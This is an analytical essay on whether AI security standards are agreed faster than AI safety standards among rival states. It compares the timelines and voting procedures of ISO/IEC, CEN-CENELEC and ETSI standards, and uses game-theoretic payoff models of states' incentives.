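# Why security-framed AI standards reach agreement faster among rival states

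## What separates an AI security standard from an AI safety standard, and how do states agree on one?

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or guidelines for many organisations to apply in the same way. Under the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which Roberts and Ziosi use in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the participants must also settle the text by consensus and a recognised body must approve it. ISO and IEC opened a committee on artificial intelligence in 2017, and European bodies are writing their own AI standards, some to support the EU's AI Act.

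An AI security standard aims to protect an AI system, its data and its model from deliberate attack. An AI safety standard aims to prevent the system from harming people or society, whether or not anyone attacks it. Many people who work on AI governance expect states to agree on security standards sooner, even states that compete for power and distrust each other, chiefly the United States and China. Whether they are right depends partly on where the line between the two kinds of standard falls, and partly on what counts as agreement between states, which involves less than the word suggests.

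### One model, two ways to fail

A hospital might use a machine-learning model to rank the patients in its emergency department by urgency. An attacker could slip false records into the developer's training data that pair early signs of sepsis with a low urgency score. The model would learn the pairing and send patients with sepsis to the back of the queue. Specialists call this data poisoning. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary of the European Standard on AI security, lists it among the risks that traditional software does not have.

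Security specialists sort attacks by the property they damage. ISO's scope statement for its information security committee names the three classic properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, along with accountability. Poisoning damages integrity because it alters the data and, through it, the model. An attacker who copied the patient records or the model itself would damage confidentiality, and one who flooded the service with requests until the nurses got no scores would damage availability.

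In a second case, there is no attacker. The developer trained the model on genuine records, but they came from a hospital with mostly young patients, so the model never learned that older people can have sepsis without a fever. An elderly patient waits just as long as in the first case and may die as a result. Every security control worked, so this is a safety failure.

*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes security incidents from safety incidents by whether there is an attacker. Its safety examples include a voice assistant that recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, and its security examples include a fraud in which criminals allegedly used face-swapping to get past facial recognition. The people in charge have to handle the two kinds of problem differently. To guard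 against poisoned training data, the developer checks where the data came from and who could change it. If the problem is a blind spot that makes a hospital's model miss emergencies, the developer tests the model on the patients it will be used for, and someone has to decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable. Security teams may also keep a weakness quiet until they can patch it, so that other attackers don't learn about it, while a hospital that finds a blind spot has no adversary to hide it from.

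The boundary between AI security and AI safety is less clear in practice than on paper, and even less clear in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both. The OECD post treats security as the part of safety that involves malicious actors. That seems right for the hospital, because poisoning is a security failure that leads to a safety failure. An AI security standard covers the part of that chain that involves the attacker, so it would not help the elderly patient in the second case.

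### The committees and their voters

Two of the four most important committees are part of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. The older one, SC 27, covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy, and develops the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), SC 27 has 55 participating and 39 observing countries, up from 18 participating countries in 1990. The German standards institute, DIN, runs its secretariat. SC 42 covers artificial intelligence, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat.

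ISO defines SC 42's scope as standardisation in the area of artificial intelligence, so it is not officially a "safety committee". Meeting records published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) list projects on the treatment of unwanted bias, human oversight and functional safety, but also on data quality and a reference architecture for knowledge engineering. The same records show that SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to work with SC 27 in 2019 and has renewed it several times since, because AI security falls between the two committees.

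The other two committees are European. JTC 21 belongs jointly to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards. Its scope, as reproduced by the Luxembourg quality portal Portail Qualité, commits it to producing documents that underpin EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values". The scopes of SC 27 and SC 42 contain no comparable phrase. The other committee, Securing Artificial Intelligence, is part of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and began as a less formal specification group. According to ETSI, the change of status lets it contribute directly to standards that the EU requests. Despite the committee's name, its work extends beyond security, and ETSI (2026) lists the misuse of AI by malicious actors and the "societal and safety impacts" of AI among its tasks. A document's own scope clause therefore determines whether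 it is a security standard or a safety standard, and the committee that produced it is a poor guide.

In ISO and IEC, each country votes through one national standards body. The United States votes through ANSI, which *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists as a participating member of both SC 27 and SC 42. China acts through the Standardization Administration of China, which ISO/TC 154's *Standardization Administration of China* describes as representing Chinese interests in ISO and IEC. It supplies officers to both committees. An American chairs SC 42, and a Chinese convenor runs one of its working groups. In SC 27, an editors' list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) names American and Chinese co-editors on the same project. The EU has no vote. The European Commission takes part as a liaison organisation, and European countries vote individually, each with the same weight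 as China or the United States.

"States agree" is therefore shorthand. The experts who draft a text in a working group serve in a personal capacity, and the chair has to set national positions aside. A national body is supposed to collect the views of all interested parties in its country, including companies, before it votes.

Neither rival votes on a European Standard. In CEN, only the national members vote, not interested parties, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. *How are standards drafted*, a guide from the small-business association SBS, adds that these votes are weighted by country. ETSI's members, which include companies, vote directly on ETSI Standards and ETSI Guides. For a full European Standard, national standards organisations decide through a combined public enquiry and weighted vote, according to ETSI's *Standards making process*. The AI security standard EN 304 223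 took that route. Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, traces it from a British code of practice through an ETSI specification to the national ballot, in which the British Standards Institution took part although the United Kingdom has left the EU.

Only the ISO and IEC ballots can directly show rival states agreeing, because a European vote shows agreement only among Europeans, however others later use the text.

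### From proposal to publication

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure for developing standards, and its current edition is the first to apply a single set of rules to both organisations. In an optional preliminary stage, a committee can study a topic that is not ready for a formal proposal. If the topic does not become a formal proposal within 24 months, the central office cancels it.

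The process formally starts with a new work item proposal, which the committee's participating members vote on, normally over twelve weeks. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of them (four in a small committee) must also promise experts to do the work. A country's no vote counts only if the country justifies it.

A working group then writes a draft and revises it until its experts reach consensus. The whole committee gets eight weeks by default, and sixteen at most, to comment on that draft. National bodies are meant to settle their disagreements over technical content at this committee stage, and the committee must answer every comment. The chair may circulate several drafts, or skip the stage if the experts already agree.

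Next comes the enquiry stage, the first formal vote on the text. All national bodies of ISO and IEC may take part, including those that have never joined the committee, and they have twelve weeks. The draft passes if it meets two tests:

- at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A body that opposes a draft for political reasons must therefore state its objection in technical terms, or its vote won't count.

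A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise, the committee normally revises it and the national bodies vote again, over six weeks and under the same two tests. Nobody may change the technical content at this point. The central office then has six weeks to publish the standard.

Suppose all 55 participating members of SC 27 vote, with no abstentions and no votes from other countries. The two-thirds rule requires 37 votes in favour, but under the quarter rule fourteen votes against would defeat the draft, so it effectively needs 42. Neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone, so publication does not prove that both voted yes. Roberts and Ziosi also found very little public data on who proposes standards and who drafts them.

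The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, but most of the time goes into drafting and settling comments. A project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months lapses automatically, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to twelve months. These are the 2026 rules, and older projects ran under earlier editions with somewhat different periods. An ISO account of the procedure, for example, gives two months for the final vote.

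### What consensus means

Before a draft goes to the enquiry vote, the chair must judge that the participating members have reached consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no "sustained opposition" on a point of substance from any important group with a stake in the matter. The committee must also have tried to take every party's views into account and resolve conflicting arguments.

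Opposition counts as "sustained" only if the opponent states the objection at meetings with minutes and keeps to it, and an important part of the interests concerned shares it. The committee's leadership decides whether the opposition meets this test. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but does not have to succeed. ISO/IEC says explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto. The leadership can record the objection and carry on, and the objector can appeal. If there is doubt about consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may settle it.

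So a determined minority can lose, but committees often reach more agreement than the rules require, at least on matters of organisation. According to the header of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the resolutions passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. Those resolutions mostly manage the work programme and reveal little about how hard members argued over any particular text. Still, a chair who wants a smooth ballot has an obvious reason to soften a disputed clause beforehand, whatever the rules would allow.

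### Requirements, guidance and the force of law

The type of document determines what the members have agreed to. ISO and IEC publish four main types, and the weaker ones need fewer votes to pass.

| Document | What it may contain | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements or guidance | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
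| Technical Specification | Requirements or guidance, often on a subject still in development | Two thirds of participating members voting |
| Publicly Available Specification | Requirements or guidance for an urgent market need, with a life of six years at most | Simple majority of participating members voting |
| Technical Report | Information only | Simple majority of participating members voting |

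The weaker types also serve as a fallback. When a committee cannot settle the technical issues in time, or a draft International Standard fails its vote, the committee may turn the text into a Technical Specification. A count of "agreed documents" that combines the four types would give a fallback specification, or a survey of the field, the same weight as a full standard.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation that it may decline. In the hospital case, an auditor can check the clause "the developer shall verify the source of all training data" and fail a developer who has not complied. If the clause said "should", a developer who verified nothing could still claim to follow the document. ETSI marks the difference at the front of its texts. The list of verbs in *Securing Artificial Intelligence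 (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions*, a Technical Specification, starts at "shall", whereas the list in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement*, a Technical Report, starts at "should".

A full International Standard can contain either guidance or requirements. Roberts and Ziosi describe ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, as guidance, while ISO/IEC 27001, on information security management, contains requirements against which auditors certify companies.

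Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but Roberts and Ziosi point out that the exceptions are broad. Europe has a stronger mechanism. CEN's members must adopt a European Standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, whereas ISO's members can choose whether to adopt an ISO standard. If the EU also cites a European Standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. For drafts intended as harmonised standards, CENELEC's *Formal Vote* provides for an outside assessment before the members vote.

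The standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act are meant to give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the Act. EN 304 223 is also a European Standard and contains requirements, but its entry in the Estonian catalogue (EVS, 2025) lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A company can meet every requirement in it without gaining a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

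## Are security standards in fact agreed faster?

The best evidence that security standards move quickly is EN 304 223, ETSI's AI security standard, which went from technical specification to full European Standard in eight months. But ISO/IEC 27090, an AI security standard on which the United States and China could both vote, took about four years. A third security text, which CEN and CENELEC are writing to support the EU's AI Act, reached public enquiry more than eight months late, in the same month as the draft on risk management.

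The table compares these three with the closest safety standards, none of which is a perfect match. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover how an organisation manages its AI work, which includes preventing harm but also much else, so they are safety standards only in a loose sense. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, fits the definition better because it deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For the three texts that the European Commission requested, time is measured from its request in May 2023.

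| Standard | Start | Finish | Months taken | Type and legal effect | Could the US and China both vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, AI security | 2022 | October 2026 | 45 to 57 | International Standard, guidance; voluntary | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | 2017 or later | 2023 | 84 at most | International Standard, requirements; voluntary | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, functional safety of AI | 2017 or later | Unfinished in July 2026 | Still open | Technical Specifications; voluntary | Yes |
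| EN 304 223, AI security | April 2025, as a specification | December 2025 | 8 | European Standard, requirements; no presumption of conformity | No |
| prEN 18282, AI cybersecurity | May 2023 | Unfinished in July 2026 | 36 to reach enquiry | Draft European Standard; meant to give a presumption of conformity | No |
| prEN 18228, AI risk management | May 2023 | Unfinished in July 2026 | 36 to reach enquiry | Draft European Standard; meant to give a presumption of conformity | No |
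| EN 18286, AI quality management | May 2023 | Approved June 2026 | 37, of which 29 to reach enquiry | Harmonised European Standard | No |

### Four years for a text open to both rivals

SC 27 began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a consultant's blog post written at the final-draft stage. ISO/IEC records that voting and comments on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. The draft International Standard, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), followed in April 2025, and German experts had until 9 July to comment on it. The final draft went out in 2026, and the finished standard, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October 2026.

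The project took between 45 and 57 months, a range because the blog post gives only the year it started, compared with 38 weeks for the default voting and comment periods. The next draft appeared about a year after comments closed on the committee draft. That there was a final draft suggests the committee was still changing technical content after the 2025 vote. If members formally approved the project in 2022, it would have exceeded the 36-month limit in today's rules and needed an extension.

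That is slow but not unusual. According to the same post, an ISO standard normally takes three years or more, because aligning everyone involved requires effort and the technology changes daily. The security subject did not visibly speed up the process here, and this is the kind of ballot where the claim about rival states matters most.

The publication date also doesn't show whether the rivals agreed. The public entries for ISO/IEC 27090 list stages and dates but not national votes. Because the standard passed, no more than a quarter of the votes were against it, so if the United States or China tried to block it, the attempt failed. It is plausible that both voted yes, since nobody has to follow the guidance, but that is an inference.

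SC 42, the AI committee, has a mixed record over the same years. It published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, at least two years and nine months before SC 27 published its security guidance, ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC 42001 should have been harder to agree on, since it contains requirements and ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance. But SC 42 has existed since 2017 and may have started work much earlier than SC 27 did. If SC 42 began the project after March 2020, ISO/IEC 42001 took less time than ISO/IEC 27090, even assuming the latest possible start date for ISO/IEC 27090. If it began earlier, ISO/IEC 27090 may have taken less time.

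Other SC 42 projects offer mixed evidence. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists a Technical Specification on the treatment of unwanted bias, published in 2024. Fairness is among the most contested subjects in AI standards, yet the committee published this text two years before the security guidance, although a Technical Specification needs fewer votes. On the other hand, the functional safety series and a standard on guidance for human oversight were still under development in July 2026. The draft ballot on the oversight standard had opened in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

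These dates don't support the idea that rivals agree on security sooner. They don't support the opposite either, because some of SC 42's unfinished projects may turn out slower than ISO/IEC 27090, depending on when they started.

### Eight months at ETSI

The ETSI standard moved much faster, and its history helps to explain why. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Britain's technology department then drew on them to write a code of practice on AI cyber security, with input from the NCSC and international partners. Hall, who works for that department, says the European Standard builds on this earlier work and turns its principles into testable requirements.

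ETSI published the technical specification in April 2025, along with a technical report on how to implement it. The approval procedure for the full standard ran from 8 September to 8 December. Hall mentions an online consultation on 6 November and says organisations that already know the specification will recognise the principles in the standard.

The adoption of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) set deadlines for national bodies. They had to announce the standard by 31 March 2026, then publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting national standards by 30 September.

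Eight months understates how long the process took, because the drafters were working from existing text when they started in April 2025. Counting from the guidelines of November 2023, it took 25 months, still well under the 45 months or more that ISO/IEC 27090 took. But British and American agencies had written the guidelines, a British ministry had turned them into a code, and European national bodies then voted on a text whose substance had been public for months.

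The legal stakes were also low. The standard lists the AI Act only among its background references, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Friendly voters, a ready-made text and little legal weight could each have sped up agreement, whether or not the standard was about security. The standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act help separate these explanations.

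### The EU's cybersecurity, risk and quality standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver a set of standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. It later adopted a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU presentation. The set includes standards on cybersecurity, risk management and quality management. JTC 21 is responsible for all three, the same 34 countries vote on them, and all three are meant to give companies a presumption of conformity. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as standards work allows, but it covers only agreement among Europeans.

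The quality management standard went first. JTC 21 put a draft to an internal ballot in June 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that it received a substantial number of comments. CEN-CENELEC had planned to open the public enquiry on 10 September 2025 but opened it on 30 October, fifty days late. According to Smith in *Artificial Intelligence*, countries had twelve weeks to vote and comment, until 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost six months before the due date in CEN's catalogue.

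The result, EN 18286, was the first standard approved in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. By coincidence, ISO and IEC published their AI security guidance on the same day. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, especially Article 17, which covers quality management for high-risk systems.

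The cybersecurity draft was delayed longer. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, two weeks before the quality management draft's due date. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, 253 days late.

ETUC's December 2025 newsletter explains part of the delay. The Commission had reviewed the working draft and identified improvements needed before the draft could serve as a harmonised standard. The drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite. It hoped to have a new version before Christmas and to settle the comments by the end of January 2026, but the enquiry opened more than three months after that.

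The risk management standard is the nearest safety counterpart, and it also reached enquiry in May 2026. ETUC reports that in December 2025 the working group was dealing with more than 400 reconsideration requests and reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applied to. ETUC also reports that the group had set aside earlier contributions on a catalogue of risks to finish sooner. The resulting text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets them decide the acceptable levels.

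German experts could comment on the cybersecurity draft until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Portail Qualité's list from that month shows both drafts still under development. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard. Such forecasts can be too pessimistic. The quality management standard was forecast for 31 January 2027 when it was at the same stage, but was published about half a year before that date.

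When the committee, voters and legal purpose were the same, the cybersecurity draft was finished no faster than the risk management draft, and both were finished well after the quality management draft. A supporter of the security advantage could object that completion time is the wrong measure of agreement. The cybersecurity draft was late because the Commission found it inadequate, whereas the risk management draft faced hundreds of objections. On that view, people agreed more easily about security but wrote a poor first text.

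This answer has some merit, since an unsatisfactory draft is a different problem from a dispute, and 400 requests do look like a dispute. But ETUC gives no comparable figure for cybersecurity, and JTC 21's projects are confidential while they are under way, so outsiders can't tell how many objections the cybersecurity draft attracted. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Accepting the answer also means giving up the original claim, because the standard doesn't arrive any sooner if security experts agree easily but need as long to produce a usable text.

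The quality management standard may have had a head start, as the ETSI standard did. Its annexes map its clauses to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and to ISO/IEC 42001. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) rates the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high on planning, documentation and management responsibility, but much lower on controls for individual AI systems, such as reporting serious incidents. The drafters therefore still had plenty of new text to agree. Even so, both of the faster European texts drew on earlier documents, and only one is about security.

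The most revealing comparison is perhaps between the two European security standards, EN 304 223 and prEN 18282. Both contain requirements and deal with attacks such as data poisoning, and European national bodies decide on both. ETSI finished EN 304 223 eight months after the specification, or 25 months after the guidelines. CEN and CENELEC needed 36 months from the request just to bring prEN 18282 to enquiry. The obvious difference is legal effect. Unlike EN 304 223, prEN 18282 has to satisfy the Commission that it is good enough to stand in for part of the AI Act, and the Commission sent the drafters back to work when it did not.

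The head start also distorts this comparison, so legal effect can't explain the whole difference. ETUC reports that Commission officials attribute the delays across the whole programme largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

From now on, the European dates will be a less reliable measure of how quickly agreement was reached. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If a draft then does well at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and hold the comments over for the next version. EN 18286 went through a formal vote. If the cybersecurity and risk management standards skip theirs, they may be finished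 several months sooner without anybody having agreed any faster.

The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. A 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, on EUR-Lex, cites the delayed preparation of standards. Naderi and colleagues give the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### What China signed in November 2023

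Two political documents published in November 2023 are evidence against the claim. Its supporters might look to such documents for earlier evidence because standards take a long time to develop.

Judging by signatures alone, the United States and China agreed on AI safety but not on AI security in November 2023. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at the start of the month. Near the end of the month, the NCSC and CISA released guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, but China's agencies did not.

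The contrast between the Bletchley Declaration and the guidelines is not enough to refute the claim that security standards are agreed faster. The declaration is a general statement about the risks of advanced AI and the need to cooperate on them, which a government could sign without changing anything its companies do, whereas the guidelines are practical advice for developers. China's absence from the list also doesn't show that it refused, because two allied agencies wrote the text and gathered support from their partners without testing whether a rival would accept it.

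Still, the pair fits poorly with the claim that a security label brings rivals together. The declaration at least shows that the word "safety" did not keep China away when the commitments were general enough.

### How the same dates can give opposite answers

With so few cases, seemingly minor choices can distort a comparison, and the start date matters most. DIN has two project records for prEN 18282, the cybersecurity draft, with the same work item number. The one in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) begins on 2 October 2024, and the other begins on 5 November. Counted from the October date, the cybersecurity draft took 19 months to reach enquiry, while the quality management draft took 29 months from the Commission's request. Comparing those two figures makes the cybersecurity draft look ten months faster. When both are counted from the request, the cybersecurity draft took 36 months,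 seven months longer than the quality management draft.

The time taken for the ETSI standard depends just as much on the starting point. It took three months from the start of the approval procedure, eight from the specification and 25 from the guidelines. For ISO/IEC 27090, the figure is about 18 months from the draft International Standard, 31 from the close of comments on the committee draft and at least 45 from the start of the project. ETSI was faster from each comparable point, but comparing its eight months with the full life of the ISO/IEC project greatly exaggerates its lead.

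The type of document also complicates comparisons of speed. Guidance should be easier to agree than requirements, and a Technical Specification easier than an International Standard. Adopting somebody else's finished text is easier still. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC opened a twelve-week enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European Standard. Counting from the start of that enquiry would make it seem that Europe had agreed an AI management standard within months, when SC 42 had already completed the text by 2023.

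The EU result depends on whether EN 18286 counts as a safety standard, and its scope supports either reading. It contains explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it defines quality as meeting the Act's requirements and, by CEN-CENELEC's description, also addresses cybersecurity. Safety standards came out well ahead of security standards if EN 18286 is included among them, but the two are level if it is excluded as a standard about company procedures.

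A committee can also change a standard's scope during drafting. The committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090 covered security threats and "failures" in AI systems, while the published version covers threats and "compromises". A failure need not involve an attacker, so the later wording looks narrower. If the change did remove a difficult subject, the committee reached agreement partly by covering less.

A comparison limited to published standards also leaves out the slowest projects. In July 2026 it would have excluded the cybersecurity draft from the security side, and the risk management draft and the functional safety series from the other. The averages on both sides would have understated how long the work was taking.

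### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that security standards are agreed faster may mean faster among allies, faster when the standards are voluntary, or faster among rivals. Only the last would make security a promising place to start with China, and it has the least support. ISO/IEC 27090, a security standard, took around four years with both the United States and China entitled to vote, and SC 42's management system standard was published well before it. The Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed in November 2023, was about safety rather than security.

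Voluntary status and an electorate of allies are not enough to make a security standard fast. ISO/IEC 27090 is voluntary guidance and has still been slow, and prEN 18282 has an electorate of allies but reached enquiry 253 days late. EN 304 223, which was agreed quickly, had both conditions and also a text that two allied governments had largely prepared in advance. The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that allies can agree quickly on a voluntary security standard when they start from a good draft. That claim rests on a single case, and a safety standard might have been agreed just as fast under the same conditions.

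## Why would states that distrust each other want the same security rules?

A state benefits from protecting its AI systems even if its rivals don't protect theirs. If an American hospital checks where its training data came from, its triage model becomes harder to poison, whether or not any Chinese hospital does the same. But a state that makes its developers hold back a powerful model for six months of extra safety tests may see a rival's developers release theirs first. On this argument, states already want to do what security rules require, whereas safety rules may put them behind a rival unless they can trust it to slow down too.

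That gives each state a good reason to secure its own systems, a weaker reason to want the same rules as a rival, and hardly any reason to want the rival's rules to be strong.

### Three sets of payoffs

In the table, a state and its rival each decide whether to adopt a common rule. The points are invented and show how well the state does in each case. The rival faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

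| Kind of rule | Both adopt | The state adopts alone | The rival adopts alone | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety restraint | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Security, with spying | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

In the plain security case, a state that adopts the rule gets 2 points for the protection it provides, and a third if its rival adopts it too, because companies can then sell in both markets after one set of checks. A state that stays out gets 0 whatever its rival does. Each state therefore does better by adopting, so neither government has to trust the other or check up on it.

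Safety restraint reverses this. If the rival holds back, the state gets 1 by holding back too and 2.5 by racing ahead. If the rival races, the state gets -1.5 by holding back and 0 by racing. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0 when mutual restraint would have given each of them 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

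The contrast depends on how much the rules make developers give up, and plenty of safety work doesn't require restraint. A developer who tests a triage model on elderly patients ends up with a model that misses fewer emergencies. Hospitals may be readier to buy it, so the testing can pay for itself whatever foreign competitors do. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is closer to this kind of work than to a pause on powerful models, so the restraint payoffs are little help in judging how hard it was to agree on.

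Security can also slow a developer's work. To protect a model from a foreign intelligence service, a developer may have to keep it on isolated computers and give only a few researchers access. Suppose this lowered the security payoffs of any state that adopted the rule by 2.5 points. A state that adopted alone would end up at −0.5, and two that adopted together would each get 0.5. Adopting would then benefit a state only if its rival adopted too, and each government would want some assurance of that first. So the shared-interest argument contrasts protection that requires little sacrifice with restraint that requires a lot, which is narrower than a contrast between security and safety.

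### Settling on a rule and keeping to it

Scholars of international relations have long distinguished agreements that need policing from those that don't. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) describes two situations in which self-interested states do better by deciding jointly. In a collaboration problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each state's best individual choice leads to an outcome that all of them dislike. An agreement then needs a way to detect cheating and make members comply. In a coordination problem, the states want to avoid the same bad outcome and more than one rule would prevent it, though they may disagree about which is best.

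Once states have settled a coordination problem, the agreement enforces itself in Stein's strict sense, meaning that a state that breaks the rule is immediately harmed by its own act, without anyone having to punish it. A driver who ignores a traffic light is harmed in this way. So, to a lesser degree, is a government that abandons a common technical standard, because its exporters are left with products that foreign customers can't connect to anything.

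Stein doubts that repeated interaction does much to help states cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Some scholars thought it could lead players to cooperate on their own, since each could punish the other's cheating in the next round. In Stein's view, though, states would have to expect the rounds to continue indefinitely, and the stakes are usually so high that fear of being exploited keeps them from cooperating. Both reasons for doubt seem stronger for advanced AI if governments believe that whoever gets ahead first may stay ahead.

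It would still be a mistake to see the prisoners' dilemma everywhere, as Snidal (1985) warned in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*. With the plain security payoffs, the states do not even face a coordination problem, because neither needs an agreement to avoid a bad result. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane calls such cases "harmony", which he distinguishes from cooperation, because each side's selfish policy already serves the other's goals. Stein also allows that some standards, such as the common calendar, may reflect harmonious interests.

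When states' interests already align, agreement is easier but less important. If the United States and China would each secure their systems anyway, a committee can add only the benefit of having the same rule. That may be partly why nobody hurried ISO/IEC 27090, the AI security guidance, since both countries could keep protecting their own systems during the four years it took.

The states may also fight over how to divide the extra point. Suppose each state gets 2 points from protecting itself under its own rules. A common text based on American practice might add 0.9 for the United States, whose companies already comply, and 0.1 for China, whose companies would have to change their products. A text based on Chinese practice would do the reverse. Either text leaves both governments better off than none, but each has a good reason to hold out for the one based on its own practice.

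Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found disputes of this kind throughout the history of international communications. States usually disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes in which no state can do better without another doing worse. They were seldom stuck with an outcome that all of them wanted to leave. Power largely decided which point they chose. No state could settle the allocation of radio frequencies alone, so governments built common rules, which later changed as their relative power did. They built no common rules for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was lopsided and governments disagreed on basic principles.

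A self-enforcing agreement can take a long time to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that bargaining and enforcement are two phases of the same problem, and that expecting a deal to last makes it easier to enforce but harder to negotiate, because a poor bargain will hurt for longer. Weak incentives to cheat make security standards easier to enforce, but they don't guarantee that states will agree on them quickly.

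Encryption is a current example. Quantum computers may one day break much of the encryption now in use, so every country with secrets needs a replacement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already has post-quantum standards. China started its own international competition in February 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026 for researchers anywhere to attack, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report. Researchers at one Finnish and one Chinese university compiled 556 security findings in the first two months. Chinese AI models helped find 63 of them, and the researchers rated 25 of those critical.

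Both countries face the same threat and draw on much of the same research, but they may well end up with different rules. Krasner's account would fit if each government could accept a common standard but preferred its own. Alternatively, each may be unwilling to rely on an algorithm its rival chose, for fear of a hidden weakness. A common text would then have little value to either, and better bargaining wouldn't help.

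### When a protected rival is a loss

Governments also spy, and a well-protected rival is harder to spy on. The last row of the table subtracts 1.5 points from a state's payoff whenever its rival is protected. This lowers the payoff from 3 to 1.5 when both adopt, and from 0 to −1.5 when only the rival adopts.

The state still does better by adopting, getting 1.5 points rather than −1.5 if its rival adopts and 2 rather than 0 if its rival does not. The lost intelligence doesn't affect this choice, because the loss depends entirely on what the rival does. But spying changes what the state wants its rival to do. Without spying, the state preferred a protected rival by 3 points to 2, but now it prefers an unprotected one by 2 points to 1.5.

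Such a state will accept a common text, since 1.5 is better than the 0 it gets if neither side adopts, but it has little reason to make the text stronger. It can put any strict control its own systems need into its national rules, where the rival doesn't benefit. Suppose a clause is worth 1 point to whoever follows it and takes 0.8 from the other side in lost intelligence. If the government puts the clause in its national rules, it gains the full point. If the clause is in the common text and both countries follow it, the government gains 0.2, plus whatever it values having the same clause as its rival. Unless it values that at more than 0.8, it does better to keep the clause out of the common text.

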